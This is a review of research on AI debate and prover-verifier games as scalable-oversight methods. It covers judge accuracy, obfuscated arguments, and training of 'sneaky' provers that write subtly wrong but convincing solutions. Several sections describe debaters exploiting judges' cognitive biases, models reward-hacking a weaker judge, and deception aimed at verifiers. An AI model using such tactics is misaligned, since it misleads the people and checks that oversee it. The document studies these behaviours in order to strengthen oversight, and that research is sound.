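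Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending true answers and poor at defending false ones, which left consultants arguing for wrong answers more room to improve. Wen and colleagues found a similar result with a policy that argued without an opponent or verified quotations.

### What the rival and the quotations contribute

Quotations alone can't explain the right side's advantage, since consultants had them too. But when Khan and colleagues removed quotations and left only arguments, GPT-4-Turbo became less accurate in both debate and consultancy, so the checkable text had helped the right side. When they removed the arguments and left only quotations, it became more accurate than with both, so free argument had helped the wrong side.

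The judge also had to take the checker's results into account. Under its first instructions, GPT-4-Turbo gave as much weight to unverified quotations as to verified ones. After the researchers made the instructions stricter, marking one side's quotations as unverified made that side lose more often. This is probably part of why best-of-N selection helped the side arguing for the right answer. Best-of-N debaters used more verified quotations, and a story usually contains more quotable support for the right answer.

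Human judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. A consultant can quote real sentences from the story and leave out the one that refutes its case. These mistakes suggest that a rival debater helps because it has access to the same story and a reason to quote that sentence. In 67% of the mistaken debates, the debater defending the correct answer had chosen its quotations poorly.

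Direct rebuttal seems less important, at least for language model judges. Their accuracy was highest after only one or two rounds, and in the first round neither debater has seen the other's argument. Much of the benefit may therefore come from seeing evidence for both answers side by side. Human judges may need rebuttals more, since in 26% of the debates they judged wrongly, the debater defending the correct answer hadn't adequately answered its opponent.

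The task also favoured the truth, because the researchers kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, so the story supported the right answer fairly clearly. The debaters had learned from RLHF to prefer honest answers, and sometimes conceded when they had to defend a false one. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that debaters argue more persuasively for positions they hold. Some of the advantage of arguing for the right answer could therefore come from the debaters' beliefs, and that advantage might shrink with a model that is confidently wrong or willing to deceive.

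### Trained debaters and judges without a hidden text

Best-of-N selects among a model's existing arguments, whereas reinforcement learning can teach it new ones. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) found that the benefit persisted after training. Judges became more accurate as debaters learned to win against copies of themselves.

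Later training experiments are encouraging, but their results are less clear-cut. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one model writes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies, and a language model judges the exchange. Models trained this way exploited the judge less than models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which replaces human judgements with a language model's. Wells and colleagues (2026) improved accuracy on maths by training debaters with a weaker judge, but the debaters also learned to exploit that judge.

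Debate helps less reliably when nothing is hidden from the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison from reading to maths, coding, logic and questions involving images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant's side was random, but that is an easy baseline to beat because half of the consultants are trying to mislead the judge. Without a hidden text, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Khan and colleagues also found no improvement on exam questions when GPT-4 debated and Claude 2, a weaker model, judged.

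*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky et al., 2026) gives a plausible explanation for these mixed results. On code and logic problems, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In two pairings of models where debate didn't help, the critic and judge were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Adding a critic also made these judges check the work less often, by tens of percentage points. They treated the criticism as testimony and summarised it instead of testing it.

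Removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference in these experiments. A single independent criticism provided most of the benefit with fewer resources. This agrees with the results on QuALITY after one or two rounds, although the rival there argued for another answer instead of criticising a solution.

### Recent tests with people

Newer studies with human judges mostly support debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 before and after a debate or a consultancy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) used claims about little-known developments in science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and argued from its own knowledge rather than from a text hidden from the judge. About half of the judges started with a mistaken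 belief about the general topic.

| Judges and source | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| People, Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| People, Carro and colleagues | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, Carro and colleagues | 84.9% → 90.4% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Carro and colleagues | 85.3% → 79.0% | |

The gain appears largest in the second row, but those judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, so a debate that merely confused them would also have raised their accuracy towards 50%. The percentages match 38 correct judges out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it, and 53 is not clearly better than chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that debate weakens mistaken beliefs than that it reliably leads people to the truth. The smaller gain in the first row is stronger evidence that debate leads people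 to the truth, because those judges started above 50%.

Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related claims the debaters hadn't discussed. Accuracy on those claims rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so the result provides no statistical support that the benefit carried over.

The language models had less room to improve because both started at about 85%. GPT-5.2 improved (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance (p = 0.068). More worryingly, when copies of one model discussed their verdicts as a panel, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. The reverse was true in panels of different models.

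### Biases and flaws that a rival cannot locate

An opposing debater doesn't remove the judge's own biases. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), one debater exploited a bias, such as people's tendency to favour longer arguments, and human judges sided with that debater in 121 of 196 cases (62%). Noticing the bias didn't seem to help, as 8 of the 13 judges who alluded to it still chose that debater. Judges who based their decision on inconsistencies chose the debater exploiting the bias in only 2 of 8 cases. These groups are tiny, but they suggest that attention to the logic may protect judges better than awareness of bias.

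A harder problem, called the obfuscated arguments problem, arises when the rival knows that an argument is wrong but can't find the error. Suppose a debater divides a false claim into 100 difficult subclaims, only one of which is false. If the rival has to pick one for the judge to check and can only guess, it will pick the false one 1% of the time. Otherwise, the judge checks a true subclaim and misses the error.

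Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose that the rival, called the estimator, give each subclaim a probability instead of having to name the flaw. The first debater must then argue that one of these probabilities is too high or too low. In the example, the estimator can honestly give every subclaim 99%. If the subclaims were independent, the chance that all 100 were true would be only 37%, so many small doubts can add up to a large doubt about the conclusion.

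The same arithmetic also makes debate harder for honest debaters. Raising each probability from 99% to 100% would turn that 37% into certainty, so a true conclusion supported this way would depend on differences too small to settle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require that an argument's validity not depend on arbitrarily small changes in the probabilities. Without this condition, the method may fail to establish true claims, but an honest estimator can still defeat false ones. The guarantee is mathematical and doesn't show that a language model can supply good enough probabilities.

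### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

Instead of showing the judge a rival argument, a developer can train the judge on convincing wrong arguments beforehand. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school maths problems that had known answers. A small model, the verifier, scores solutions written by a much larger one, the prover. Each round has two stages:

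1. The verifier learns from right and wrong solutions to the same problem, using the Bradley-Terry loss. In the initial round, the solutions come from the original prover. In later rounds, the data also include solutions from earlier trained provers.
2. The prover learns by reinforcement learning, with instructions to be either helpful or sneaky. The helpful role calls for right solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky role for wrong solutions that convince it.

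Both models restart from their original weights in the next round, so only the verifier's training data change. Let $v$ be a solution's score minus the average for other solutions to the same problem in the same role. The prover's reward is

$$R=\begin{cases}+v & \text{if } v>0 \text{ and the answer fits the role}\\ -v & \text{if } v>0 \text{ and it does not}\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

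A wrong solution with $v=0.8$ gets a reward of 0.8 in the sneaky role and −0.8 in the helpful role. An unconvincing solution gets −1 in either role.

Later verifiers were harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers in three ways to fool them and counted the training steps each needed. The number generally rose over the rounds. After the initial round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier about a hundredth of the prover's size (measured by pretraining computation). Against a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until round 4. Later verifiers were also better at picking a right solution from equal numbers of right and wrong ones.

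The helpful prover had a similar effect on people. Contractors made about 16,000 judgements, with 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They became faster and more accurate over the rounds. By the end, they judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, although the prover now solved more problems. Training on correct answers alone produced a prover that solved even more, but its solutions became harder to judge and eventually almost unintelligible.

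People's accuracy in judging the sneaky prover's solutions fell over the rounds. This result comes from a pilot with only 10 contractors, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it. The example solutions do show the errors becoming subtler. An early one addresses a problem about lemonade sales by discussing the meaning of "lemonade". A later one calculates how many gallons of paint to buy for 1,150 square feet at 400 square feet per gallon. Its only mistake is to give the quotient as 3.25 instead of 2.875, which leads to an answer of four gallons instead of three.

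Training therefore made both right and wrong solutions more convincing. The verifier benefited because provers took longer to find good deceptions, though they could still find them. The helpful prover's reward depended on an answer key as well as the verifier's approval, so approval alone doesn't explain its improvement. This makes the method hard to apply to moral or political arguments, where the developer would first need reliable labels.

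### Wrong solutions that look like right ones

Convincing wrong solutions are useful training examples only if their style doesn't reveal that they are wrong. Most of the helpful prover's solutions are right and most of the sneaky prover's are wrong, so a verifier could learn to recognise which prover wrote a solution instead of finding the error. The classifier that separated ChatGPT's fallacies from other arguments may likewise have learned to recognise ChatGPT's style instead of the fallacies.

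Kirchner and colleagues tested whether a very small model could tell which role had produced a solution. It succeeded almost perfectly late in the first round but did little better than chance in the last. They also tried a reward that gave a fixed penalty whenever an answer didn't fit the role. With this reward, the two roles kept distinct styles, and the verifiers did not become steadily harder to fool. Wrong solutions that resemble right ones thus seem important to the method, as with the incorrect steps that PRISM takes from the same solution.

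The separate roles may also matter. In another variant, the prover was assigned no role and was rewarded only with the verifier's score, as in ordinary RLHF. Retraining the verifier on this prover's right and wrong solutions still made it somewhat more robust, but people didn't become significantly better at judging the solutions. That comparison comes from the same flawed pilot.

How well the method worked also depended on the verifier's size. When the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size, training was unstable and the prover produced repetitive nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes. Better training settings might fix both problems.

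The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the one trained only on answers. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) splits the work between two models. One solves the problem and stays fixed, while the other learns to translate the solution into a form that a verifier can check. Judging by examples, this made solutions easier to follow without lowering accuracy, but no study with human judges has measured the improvement yet.
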